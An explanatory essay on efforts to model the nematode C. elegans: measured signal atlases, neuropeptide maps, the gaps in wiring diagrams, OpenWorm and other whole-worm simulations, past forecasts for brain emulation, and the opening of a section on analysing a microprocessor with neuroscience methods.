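Neurons store many of the drifting molecules they use for extrasynaptic signalling in packets called dense-core vesicles, and need a protein called UNC-31 to release them. Leifer's group repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms missing most of the gene for this protein. Synapses and gap junctions should still work in these mutants, so a response that disappears probably depended on the packets.

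The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections than normal worms, though many remained. Their responses also matched the wiring-based model better than those of normal worms did, but still poorly.

The clearest case was RID, the neuron whose fibre White and colleagues had found on opposite sides of the nerve ring in two worms. RID has only a few weak wired connections to other neurons, yet many neurons responded when the group activated it. Three types of sensory neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells are two or three contacts long and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four wiring diagrams. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. (Neuropeptides are small protein fragments that neurons use as signals.)

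The group then searched the whole atlas for pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but could confidently be called unconnected in the mutants, and found 53. One pair was the left and right AVD neurons, the main link between head touch and backward crawling in young larvae. Three of the four wiring diagrams show no contact between the two AVDs, and the fourth shows one very weak gap junction. Activating the right AVD still produced a robust response in the left one, and this response depended on UNC-31.

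The signals in these 53 pairs were about as fast as the other functional connections, and some signals that depended on the packets arrived in less than a second. Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow signals that adjust how responsive a neuron is. Most of the pairs also have a matching peptide and receptor, so one neuron could plausibly be signaling the other directly. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the mutation blocks this kind of release throughout the worm. In some pairs, the signal may travel by wire and need peptides only to keep a neuron along the route responsive. But the search would have missed any pair that communicates both by wire and by drifting molecules, and the researchers think the true number is higher than 53.

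In *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) used genes to map which neurons could signal to each other through peptides. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible peptide-receptor combinations and kept the 92 gene pairs with the most convincing reactions. They then looked up which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor, and linked each such pair of neurons if they were close enough.

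The researchers had to judge how close two neurons must be for a peptide from one to reach the other. They compared four rules, from no distance limit to a requirement that the neurons be in physical contact. They rejected the strictest rule because, for most of the receptors they checked, it would leave some cells that no matching peptide could reach. They concentrated on two intermediate rules, one requiring the neurons to have fibres in the same bundle and the other requiring only that they have fibres in the same region of the body.

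The map has 34 per cent of all possible links between neurons under the first rule and 44 per cent under the second, compared with 2.5 per cent for chemical synapses. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but they exchange peptide signals with much of the nervous system. Eighteen different peptide–receptor combinations link AVD and PQR, an oxygen-sensing neuron.

Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues describe the map as a draft. It shows which neurons have the equipment to signal to each other, but not whether or when they do. It also includes a third of all possible links, so it rules out very little and is less useful than the wiring diagram for choosing which neuron to kill next.

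### Limits of the atlas

The group had to accept some loss of health in the atlas worms to get all the added genes into one strain. These worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and their neurons may also pass on signals differently. The group measured responses only in worms that couldn't move, and under the microscope's usual lighting the worms had very little activity of their own.

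Steven Flavell's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has recorded more than 150 neurons in worms that were free to move and feed, Scientific American reported. These conditions are closer to ordinary life, but the researchers did not activate neurons one by one, so the recordings don't show what causes what.

Activating neurons one at a time can also miss connections. If neuron C responds only when A and B are active together, the atlas will show no connection to C from either. Responses varied in size, shape and even sign between trials and between worms. Randi and colleagues attribute this partly to the animal's internal state and recent history, and partly to differences in wiring and gene activity between worms.

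Even so, the atlas was better than the wiring at predicting which neurons tend to be active together in an unstimulated worm, a task it wasn't built for. When NeuroPAL came out in 2021, researchers could compare recordings of identified neurons with the diagram for the first time, and they found no correlation. Eviatar Yemini, who led that work, recalls in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that some colleagues couldn't believe it, while others thought hardware and software would naturally differ. When Leifer's group tested predictions of this shared activity, contact counts did badly, the wiring-based model did somewhat better, and a simulation using the measured responses did best. The simulation worked much better when the group drove the activity from a particular set of six neurons than from all of them.

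### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote in 2013 that nobody could "simply go from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons". Haspel, Boyden and colleagues quote this and agree in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), arguing that the diagram doesn't show the strength and timing of the connections or the properties of the neurons themselves.

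The wiring diagram also omits chemical modulation. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used gene activity to infer 1,940 links between neurons through monoamines, a family of signalling molecules that includes dopamine and serotonin. Of these links, 96 per cent join neurons that have no wired contact. The examples in the list of omissions below come mainly from this paper, the Princeton atlas, and experiments that Haspel and colleagues cite.

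| Missing from the diagram | Example from the worm |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit the neuron AIY with one chemical, but it also signals with a peptide, and the overall effect is to excite AIY |
| Strength | AVA responds when AVE is activated, as their many contacts suggest, but many other directly wired pairs have no measurable response |
| Timing | Monoamine signals take seconds or longer, while some peptide signals arrive in under a second |
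| Neuron dynamics | Most worm neurons don't fire the brief electrical pulses typical of larger animals, but the smell neuron AWA fires all-or-nothing pulses |
| Chemical modulation | Two neurons release tyramine, a monoamine. Of the 114 neurons with a tyramine receptor, only 7 receive a synapse from either of them |
| Learning | A worm heads for the saltiness at which it last ate, so two worms with the same wiring diagram can head for different places |

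Gene activity sometimes shows whether a connection excites or inhibits. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine onto the neuron OLL, and OLL has a type of acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, which quiets a neuron. Researchers had predicted from this that SAAD inhibits OLL, and the atlas confirmed it. Learning is harder to account for, because it can change the other properties during an experiment.

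The stomatogastric ganglion, the cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, shows how much the missing information matters. It produces a fast rhythm for the rear of the stomach and a slower one for the teeth inside it. When biologists keep the cluster alive in a dish and add a modulator such as dopamine, the speed of a rhythm and the timing of the neurons within it change, although every synapse is still in place. Randi and colleagues describe modulators like these as selecting connections from "a menu of possible latent circuits".

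A circuit's wiring doesn't determine its rhythm, and researchers can't infer the strengths of its connections from the rhythm either. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder showed that circuits with quite different neuron and synapse properties can produce nearly the same rhythm. Haspel and colleagues conclude that it is essentially impossible to work out how neurons interact from behaviour, or even from recordings of ongoing activity, so researchers have to disturb the neurons and observe the effects.

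### Models fitted to the measured signals

The worm's wiring was more informative than the 2023 comparison suggested. In a November 2024 preprint that The Transmitter describes, Matthew Creamer, Leifer and others trained a new model on part of the atlas and used it to predict the rest. The model could send signals only along connections in the real wiring diagram. It predicted the responses left out of its training, including those between neurons with no direct contact, by passing signals through the neurons in between.

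As a control, Creamer repeated the training with a scrambled wiring diagram and again with no diagram, and both versions did poorly. If the real diagram contained no useful information about the signals, the scrambled one should have done as well as the real one.

This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which refitting the signs and strengths had hardly helped the wiring-based model. The most likely explanation is that the 2023 model used fixed assumptions about how neurons behave over time, while the newer one could learn more of this behavior from the data. Leifer now says that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer adds that drifting molecules may still be very important for any individual connection, and that differences between worms could be hiding some of the molecules' effect.

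This is evidence that missing measurements caused much of the delay in the worm's case. The diagram had been available for 37 years when the atlas came out, and about a year later a model that combined the two was predicting unseen responses. But the model passes only a limited form of the prediction test, because it predicts responses from the same kind of experiment in the same immobilised worms. It doesn't pass the explanation test. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who wasn't involved, called the work a potentially significant advance but said that researchers can't tell from the model where the causality comes from. He suggested starting with a part of the network that biologists already understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

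In a companion preprint from the same group, Sophie Dvali and others compared groups of neurons that are heavily wired together with groups that respond alike when someone activates another neuron. Outside the pharynx, the groups didn't match. The best-connected neurons in the diagram were also mostly different from those in the atlas, though the two AVE neurons were among the best-connected in both. This makes it less likely that communities of neurons found in a wiring diagram, such as Emmons's ten, correspond to groups that work together.

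Other researchers have tried to predict neural activity from recordings alone, without the wiring diagram. Quilee Simeon and others pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial networks to predict each moment of activity from the moments before it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best type of network for this had units that change gradually over time and feed back into one another. Each doubling of the training data cut its prediction error by a factor of about 1.57. If the trend continued, ten times as much data would cut the error by a factor of about 4.5.

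Smooth improvement like this lets researchers estimate how much data they'd need for longer predictions. But predicting one step ahead is the easy version of the task, because calcium signals change slowly and a guess that nothing will change is often nearly right. Simeon's networks also had no information about what the worm was sensing and didn't predict its behavior.

Work since then has mostly covered only part of the brain or part of the problem. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers the premotor neurons, which control the motor neurons. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) goes further towards behaviour. Its model can generate a worm's movements from a neural recording that wasn't in the training data, and the postures it generates look just like real ones. It can also generate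 neural activity from the shape of the body.

Each experiment behind the 2026 model recorded only some of the neurons, which makes it hard to learn how all of them interact. The model therefore treats each neuron's activity as independent of the others', given the worm's behaviour. This seems to be a good approximation for predicting movement, but it leaves out the direct effects of neurons on one another, so the model is poorly suited to predicting what would happen if someone killed a neuron.

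### How much data might be enough

Haspel and colleagues argue that researchers should activate and record every neuron, in combinations, across a very large number of worms. The worms are small enough for a machine to carry them through narrow channels of fluid and line them up ten at a time, paralysed, under one microscope. Haspel and colleagues propose breeding worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying the light-sensitive protein. Most worms would have it in one, two or three neurons, and a flash of light over the whole body would activate only those. The 10 to 15 per cent of worms with the protein in no neurons would serve as controls.

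One such set-up could process an estimated 50,000 worms a year. The nervous system has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, so several set-ups could test how the first neuron in each pair affects the second.

Their estimate of the recording time depends on how complicated a neuron is:

$$T = c^2 \, K \, \Delta t_0$$

Here $\Delta t_0$ is the recording time needed to measure one simple property of a neuron, which they estimate at 10 seconds. $K$ is the number of such properties needed to describe how a neuron combines its inputs. The factor $c$ is a penalty for inputs that tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the neuron's response. Activating neurons at random breaks up these correlations and should keep $c$ between 1 and 3.

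Nobody knows $K$. If a neuron simply added up its inputs, about 30 would do. Allowing every pair of synapses to interact takes about 1,000, and allowing many three-way interactions takes about 100,000. Haspel and colleagues chose 10,000 and the worst case for $c$, which gives

$$T = 3^2 \times 10{,}000 \times 10 \text{ s} = 900{,}000 \text{ s}$$

They convert this to 250 days, but 900,000 seconds is 250 hours, or a little over ten days. Their example divides the time into 10-second experiments on 90,000 worms, which one set-up could finish in just under two years. With $K$ at 1,000 the total falls to 25 hours, and with $K$ at 100,000 it rises to 2,500 hours, or 900,000 worms.

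Haspel and colleagues estimate that 250 hours of recording are necessary, at about ten scans of the entire worm a second. The Princeton group's atlas has at most 75 hours, from 113 worms, at two scans a second of the head alone. That is at most about 6 per cent of the estimated number of scans, and all of the data come from activating one neuron at a time.

These figures cover only the time worms spend under the microscope, not the years it would take to automate the handling of the animals, speed up the imaging and identify neurons reliably in tens of thousands of worms. The proposal also excludes learning and other slow behaviours from its first target, because the experiments last only seconds or minutes. It is best read as evidence that the amount of data is manageable, not that the project would take two years.

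Even if everything worked, the resulting model might not be easy to understand. Haspel and colleagues suggest fitting a transformer, the type of artificial network that most language models use, for each neuron. The finished model would contain hundreds of trained networks, and researchers would still have to work out what those networks were doing. Experiments on the model would, however, be much quicker and cheaper than experiments on worms.

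In October 2025, two members of the group, Edward Boyden and Konrad Körding, wrote in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that there was still too little data to model the whole worm. They also objected that the wiring, gene activity and neural recordings came from different animals, which makes them difficult to combine.

One proposed remedy is to collect all the data from the same worm. Researchers would activate and record its neurons while it was alive, then preserve it and map its wiring and molecules with expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a microscope can pick out finer detail. With enough such worms, they could learn to predict how a neuron behaves from the molecules it contains, and might eventually do the same in animals too large to test neuron by neuron.

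Boyden and Körding would check the model with experiments like the ones on PDB. Researchers would remove an ion channel or activate a neuron in the model, predict the effect, and then do the same to a real worm.

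## OpenWorm and other attempts to simulate the whole worm

Creamer's model predicts how the neurons of a paralysed worm respond to one another. A simulation of the whole worm also needs muscles, a body and something to crawl on. Researchers started trying to build one in the 1990s. At the time, nobody had measured the signals between most of the worm's neurons, so they had to get the signs and strengths of the connections some other way.

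### The first projects

Two groups announced plans for a complete simulated worm in the late 1990s. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon, was to include the body, every neuron, every synapse and all the worm's senses. OpenWorm's history of earlier projects lists four NemaSys papers from 1997 and 1998 on pieces of the model. The group worked mostly on chemotaxis, the way a worm steers towards a chemical, and never finished the rest of the model.

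The Perfect C. elegans Project, led by Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, published an initial report in 1998 describing an incomplete simulation. In his 2011 blog post *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, Jeff Kaufman wrote that he found nothing from the project after that and couldn't tell whether NemaSys had ever received funding. Neither project got far enough for its failure to be much evidence that the worm is hard to simulate.

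The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University, around 2004, had the narrower aim of simulating a worm that would back away from a poke on the head. Michiyo Suzuki and colleagues had the wiring but not the strengths of the connections, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. The computer starts with many random sets of strengths, scores each by how well the simulated worm behaves, keeps the best, mixes and alters them at random, and repeats. The search eventually found strengths that made the worm back away.

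Kaufman called this step "kind of cheating". The search was designed to find strengths that produce a retreat, so the retreat is not evidence that a real worm uses those strengths. In a toy example of this problem, a touch cell connects to an interneuron with strength $a$, and the interneuron connects to a motor neuron with strength $b$. A touch of size 1 gives the motor neuron an activity of $a \times b$. Suppose positive activity makes the worm back up and negative activity makes it go forward.

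| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Touch the head | Activate the interneuron directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Backs up | Backs up |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | Backs up | Goes forward |

A search that scores models only on their response to touch will accept either one. To choose between them, someone has to activate the interneuron in a real worm. A handful of behaviours can't determine the strengths of the thousands of connections in the real nervous system.

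Creamer also fitted his model to data, which is normal in science, but he tested it on responses left out of the training. Most whole-worm simulations have not been tested this way.

### How OpenWorm began

On 1 January 2010 the software engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience PhD student in San Diego, took up the idea, and early in 2011 they founded OpenWorm with a few others. Within weeks they had discovered CyberElegans, a simulated worm that Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin were building in Russia, and both joined. According to *Web-Based Interfaces for Virtual C. elegans Neuron Model Definition*, Palyanov's three-dimensional worm was the starting point for OpenWorm's work on the body.

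OpenWorm's members knew about the problem with fitting. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that a model that behaves identically to the worm is "necessary, but not sufficient", because biologists need to match their laboratory measurements to something in the simulation. The project therefore planned to build the simulation up from the biology. It also planned to make the simulation modular, so that a researcher could replace a crude model of a neuron with a detailed one and see whether the simulated worm's behaviour changed.

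Szigeti and colleagues also discussed a test proposed by the computer scientist David Harel, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. An expert chooses an experiment and what to measure, then receives unlabelled results from a real worm and a simulated one. If she can't reliably tell which is which, the simulation passes for those conditions. This is a demanding version of the simulation test because the expert could ask for almost anything, including learning or sleep. At the time, OpenWorm had much less data to compare its worm with, since the main database of worm behaviour covered only worms moving on a layer of bacteria.

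### The model of the neurons

OpenWorm simulates the nervous system with software called c302. A user chooses which neurons to include and how detailed each should be. In the simplest version, a neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires and resets. In the most detailed version, each neuron has its real shape and a set of ion channels, the pores that let electric charge through a cell's membrane.

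Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018), in *c302*, explain where the default values come from, and Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, an overview of the project, describe the data on ion channels:

| Part of the model | Source of the values |
| --- | --- |
| Which cells connect, and by how many contacts | Measured in electron micrographs |
| Positions and shapes of the neurons | Measured from the worm's anatomy |
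| Sign of each chemical synapse | Guessed: inhibitory if the sending neuron releases the chemical GABA, otherwise excitatory |
| Strength of each connection | Assumed to be proportional to the number of contacts |
| Electrical properties of neurons | One set of values for all neurons |
| Electrical properties of muscles | Published models based on recordings from worm muscle |
| Ion channels | Measured for a small minority; contributors had to estimate the rest from similar channels in other animals |
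| Drifting molecules such as neuropeptides | Not included, though OpenWorm had collected data on them |

The rule for signs is a reasonable first guess, but it gets some connections wrong. For example, c302 by default treats SAAD's connection to OLL as excitatory, although it is inhibitory. The Princeton atlas also showed that contact counts are a poor guide to connection strength.

Gleeson and colleagues demonstrated c302 with a 39-neuron model of crawling. The two AVB interneurons, 18 B-type motor neurons and 19 D-type motor neurons were connected to the muscles of the body wall. In a five-second run, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm.

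Much of this behaviour came from the researchers' assumptions. They gave every synapse the same strength, regardless of the number of contacts, and chose the signs of the connections between motor neurons to produce crawling. They kept AVB active with a steady current and fed a rhythm into the first two B-type neurons and the head muscles. They also added extra connections along the body to stand in for the way real worms sense their own bending. So the simulation shows that a chain of neurons can pass a rhythm along, but it doesn't explain where the rhythm comes from, which is one of the main things a biologist would want to know. Gleeson and colleagues presented the assumptions as preliminary and in need of experimental testing.

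### The model of the body

Sibernetic, OpenWorm's physics program, represents the worm and its surroundings as particles. Liquid particles push against one another and flow. Springs join the particles of solid tissue, and some of these springs represent muscle and contract when they receive a signal. The simulated worm is an elastic shell full of pressurised liquid, with 95 muscles along the body wall.

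Sibernetic was useful in its own right. In *From decision to action*, biologists who study frog tadpoles used it to simulate one swimming. According to Kaufman, it also improved on some earlier simulated worms, which had the same friction at every point of the body and so couldn't have moved the way a worm does.

c302 calculated the calcium level in each muscle, and Sibernetic turned those levels into forces that moved the body. Sibernetic sent nothing back to c302, so the simulated neurons received no information when the body bent or bumped into something. Sarma and colleagues also report that in the combined simulation of 2018 they set the activity of the neurons by hand and calculated only its effects.

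Real behaviour depends on the missing half of this loop. A worm backs away because it senses a touch, and its movement then changes what it senses next. OpenWorm chose the worm's response to a tap on its dish as its first scientific target, partly because simulating it would require completing the loop. The simulated nervous system would also have to switch the worm from forward to backward crawling when it sensed the tap.

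Sarma and colleagues wrote that anyone could download the code and run the simulated worm, but that its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research". They expected this to change once they had finished modelling the ion channels. That was probably too hopeful, since even with correct ion channels the model would still have lacked the connection strengths, the drifting molecules and the feedback from the body.

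### Volunteers, a robot and an estimate

OpenWorm had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries by 2018, but no central source of funding. It raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in 2014, Amazon gave it computing credits, and Google paid for a few student placements. The volunteers included university researchers and professional software engineers. Sarma and colleagues write that the project had a few core members and many people who made small, occasional contributions, and that some tasks waited months for someone who could do them.

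OpenWorm is probably best known for a Lego robot. In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of its founders, connected the robot to a simulation of the worm's wiring, and news stories announced that scientists had uploaded a worm's mind. Kaufman replied with a post called *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. As far as he could tell, Busbice had set every connection to either +1 or −1, and it wasn't clear how Busbice had chosen between them. The simulated neurons fired when their inputs passed a threshold, although most of the worm's real neurons don't fire pulses.

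The robot could do some of the things a worm does, but very simple circuits between sensors and motors can also make a robot avoid obstacles. Running it with scrambled wiring, as Creamer later did with his model, would have been a better test of whether the worm's wiring mattered.

Kaufman's other objection applied to every simulation up to then. Worms learn without growing new neurons, so something about their existing connections must change. The simulations kept their connection strengths fixed, so they couldn't learn. No one had taken the strengths from a particular animal, either. Kaufman proposed training one group of worms to respond to a stimulus one way and a second group another way, then scanning and simulating both. It would be good progress if each simulated worm responded as its original had.

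In January 2015, a few weeks after the robot made the news, Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody knew how much detail the finished model would need. Three years later, Gleeson and colleagues acknowledged that this was still an open question.

OpenWorm still exists, but a researcher working on a new worm simulation writes in a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk that OpenWorm has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain, and blames a lack of data. Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025), in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, report that OpenWorm's tools still don't form a unified framework and that feedback from the body to the neurons remains unsolved. The most visible recent work on worm simulation comes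 from other groups. For example, *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) is about running worm models in NeuroML, the file format c302 uses, on a computer chip designed to imitate neurons.

### Nemaload

David Dalrymple, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought OpenWorm was starting from the wrong data. He compared the connectome to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. In 2011 he started a project called Nemaload to measure what the neurons do in living worms.

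He planned to use optogenetics. A machine would activate neurons thousands of times and record the effects, and a statistical program would choose each new experiment based on the results so far. He would then build a simulation from the measurements.

Dalrymple never got to the simulation. The Asterisk essay says he abandoned Nemaload in 2012, while OpenWorm's history says Nemaload ended in October 2013. He later wrote that if he'd started with $1 million, he wouldn't have had to cancel it when he did.

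Dalrymple's plan looks good in hindsight. Leifer's group used a similar approach for the atlas of measured signals it published in 2023, although its computer usually picked the next neuron at random. The large-scale experiments that Haspel and colleagues propose are also close to his plan, but would use many more worms.

### Newer whole-worm models

In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and others at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, in which a simulated brain and body affect each other. The model neurons have realistic shapes and connections, and the researchers adjusted the network to match recordings of activity in real worms. As the body moves through a three-dimensional fluid, the concentration of an attractive chemical around it changes. This affects the neurons, which control the muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards the chemical much as a real one does.

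Closing this loop was an advance on OpenWorm. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, suggests that such a model could replace some time-consuming experiments on living worms. That seems premature, because many different sets of connection strengths could produce zigzagging towards food. The model would be more convincing if it predicted the effect of killing a neuron before anyone had done the experiment. According to the Asterisk essay, the recent simulations still rely heavily on assumptions, though some make fewer than before.

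Kim and colleagues at first tried to avoid any fitting. Their base model, built with a framework called modWorm, covers the 279 neurons of Varshney's diagram, the muscles, a flexible two-dimensional body and feedback from the body to the neurons. The strength of each connection depends on its number of contacts and on one general value for its type. They did not adjust individual connections to produce any particular behaviour.

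In one test, they applied a travelling wave of force to the simulated body, and its postures differed from those of real worms by about 20 per cent. They then worked out what neural activity would go with those forces and let the simulated nervous system move the body. The error fell to 4.6 per cent for forward crawling and 3.6 per cent for backward crawling, which is within the normal range for real worms. This worked best when each wave took about two seconds, so the nervous system seems to work best at a particular rhythm even though nobody fitted it to one.

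The model also moves forward and backward when the researchers activate neurons that have those effects in real worms, and it reproduces the results of killing cells in the touch circuit. But it treats every synapse that uses the chemical glutamate as excitatory, which is doubtful. The touch cells release glutamate, and Chalfie's group had concluded that their chemical synapses inhibit the interneurons for the opposite direction. The base model therefore seems to get the right behaviour even though some of its excitatory connections should be inhibitory, which can happen even without fitting. Kim and colleagues then varied the model's assumptions and compared the results with experiments, but the options they considered can be combined in more than 50,000 ways, far too many to test them all.

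### Forecasts and what became of them

Kaufman had first posted his review on LessWrong, under the main title *Whole Brain Emulation*, which the 2021 follow-up by another member later reused. Larson and Dalrymple both replied to him, and the discussion produced several forecasts that are now easy to check:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | Finished with the worm in two to three years; 76 per cent chance of a complete working simulation of its nervous system by June 2014 | Did not happen |
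| Dalrymple | 2011 | 99.8 per cent chance of the same by the start of 2020 | Did not happen |
| A reader of the post | 2011 | 90 per cent chance of no emulation by 2015 | Correct |
| Kaufman | 2011 | Probably a simulation in about ten years | Did not happen |
| Author of the Asterisk essay | 2025 | Possible with today's tools, no date given | Open |

Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. When readers challenged his 99.8 per cent estimate, he divided the remaining 0.2 per cent into a 0.04 per cent chance that a disaster would disrupt neuroscience and a 0.16 per cent chance that the worm would be hard enough to take eight years. He gave the eight-year delay this low a probability even though several groups had already started the task and failed to finish it.

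He admitted that this was probably an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and said that knowing about the fallacy doesn't make it go away. He still understood what the simulations lacked better than most people did. His mistake seems to have been assuming that once he knew which measurements were needed, he could make them quickly.

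Kaufman based his forecast on the roughly 15 years he thought people had already spent on the problem, plus ten more, for a total of 25. He guessed that simulating a worm takes about a hundredth of the discovery and innovation needed to simulate a human brain, which gives 2,500 years for the human brain. He also guessed that early successes would attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold, which reduces the estimate to 250 years. In the comments on LessWrong, he counted from the 1986 diagram instead and got 350 years. He stressed how uncertain the result was.

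According to the 2021 post, neither OpenWorm nor Nemaload had produced a working simulation, and its author at first took this as a discouraging sign for brain emulation in general. People in the field replied within a week, and the author added updates that gave more weight to missing recording technology and lack of money. Dalrymple, one of those who replied, said he still hadn't found a published study that combined imaging of the whole nervous system with controlled activation of single cells, which he thought was necessary. Leifer's group published such a study two years later.

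### Why it has taken so long

The most common explanation is that nobody had measured what the models needed. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in brain emulation, told Kaufman in 2011 that David Hall, who runs WormAtlas, advised against spending any time simulating the worm with existing data. The signs of many synapses were unknown. Hayworth thought it might be easier to emulate a well-studied part of a mammal's brain, such as the retina.

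Larson disagreed because the retina had no connectome and scientists were still arguing about its cell types, whereas every neuron in the worm has a name. He also argued that an incomplete simulation would show biologists which measurements to make next. OpenWorm did identify missing data, such as measurements of ion channels, but as a volunteer project it had little ability to collect them. Hall's advice has held up better, since the most successful predictions so far came from Creamer's model, which used measurements that didn't exist in 2011.

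The Asterisk essay explains why they didn't. For decades, the main way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was patch clamping, in which a researcher attaches an electrode to a cell by hand. This is feasible for about three neurons at once, but not for 300. Much better calcium-sensitive proteins and faster microscopes arrived between 2013 and 2015, and the NeuroPAL markers followed in 2021.

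Lack of money is the second explanation. The sources don't allow a full account of the spending, but they indicate its scale. Kaufman's list of everyone who seemed to have worked on simulating the worm by 2011 has 16 names. In 2018, 43 people used OpenWorm's chat system each week. If each gave the project half a day a week, which is a guess, they were equivalent to about four full-time workers. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, across all animals. They also estimate that the original connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, or roughly $5 million in total. OpenWorm's Kickstarter campaign raised about a fortieth of that total.

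One commenter on the 2021 post compared simulating the worm to landing rockets on their tails. Airliners could land automatically in 1964, but SpaceX did not land an orbital rocket until 2015. If a poorly funded laboratory had promised such a rocket by 1980 and failed, people would have been wrong to conclude that the task would take centuries. (Another reader replied that an experimental rocket called DC-X had landed this way in 1993, on a budget of $60 million.) The comparison is a fair reason not to treat 25 years of small projects as 25 years of hard work.

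More money wouldn't necessarily have been enough, though. The Human Brain Project received about a billion euros from the European Union in 2013 to simulate the human brain, and according to the Asterisk essay, it didn't meet its goals. Dalrymple's $1 million might have kept Nemaload going, but he would have had to either develop the calcium sensors and cell markers that Leifer's group later relied on or work for years without them.

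The third explanation is that academic careers didn't reward this work. Dalrymple suggested, in his reply to the 2021 post, that a project like Nemaload was a poor choice for a scientist trying to build a career. Szigeti and colleagues complained that journals and funders did too little to make researchers share data and code, which left the results scattered in incompatible forms. Kaufman noticed that groups in the early projects would try for a while and then move on to something else. This may explain why scientists didn't always make the measurements they could, but not the lack of progress in the years when those measurements were impossible.

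The last explanation is that the worm is hard to model. It has more than 250 neuropeptides, and Szigeti and colleagues noted that biologists knew little about how most of them affect cells. Nobody knows which of these details a simulation can safely leave out.

Combining data from different animals causes another difficulty. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and others showed that a model neuron built from average measurements can behave unlike any of the neurons measured. Suppose a neuron works properly only when two of its properties multiply to 4. The neuron has values of 1 and 4 in one animal, and 4 and 1 in another. Both properties average 2.5, and 2.5 times 2.5 is 6.25, so the average neuron doesn't work. Most worm simulations combine data from many animals in roughly this way.

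The delay is probably mostly due to missing measurements, and money and careers affected how soon anyone made those measurements. We can learn much less from the record about how hard the worm would be to simulate with good data, because nobody has yet had enough good data to find out.

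## The microprocessor experiment

Nobody has complete measurements of the worm, so scientists can't use it to test whether such measurements would be enough. A few have studied the question in machines instead. Scientists can inspect every part of a machine, and engineers already know how it works, so they can check what a biologist's methods find.

### The broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik's satirical paper *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002) began this line of work. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis, yet he felt that it was becoming harder to understand. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred parts.

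They would first secure funds for a large supply of identical working radios. They would sort the parts by colour and shape, then pull parts out one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, to see what stopped the music. Someone would discover that the radio needs a long extendable metal object and name it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would find that some radios need a graphite object instead, the Really Important Component. The dispute would last until somebody discovered a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (The two objects are presumably aerials.)

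Eventually the biologists would have a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They could then replace a part that was visibly burnt. If the fault was an adjustable part at the wrong setting, they would probably never find it, because the setting doesn't show in the part's appearance or connections. The worm's wiring diagram has a similar gap, since it leaves out the signs and strengths of the connections. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman could fix the radio because engineers have a standard notation that gives each part's value and lets them calculate what the circuit will do, whereas biologists mostly draw arrows between names.

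Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, moved the story to neuroscience. One of his imaginary researchers attaches brain electrodes to a computer's circuit board, another films the heat from its parts, and another collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. They correctly learn that the disk controller is busy whenever the computer reads a file, and they even learn to diagnose broken disk controllers, but they still can't say how a computer works.

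Lazebnik and Brown wrote about imaginary researchers, so they decided how those researchers would fail. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran real analyses on a simulated chip and reported the results, some of which were partly right. Konrad Kording (also spelled Körding) later joined the group that proposed activating and recording every neuron in the worm.

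### Recovering the chip from photographs

The chip was the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s. It, or a nearly identical version, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari game console. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* gives its size as 4 by 3.5 millimetres. Its designers laid it out by hand on drafting boards, and according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, their paper drawings are long gone.

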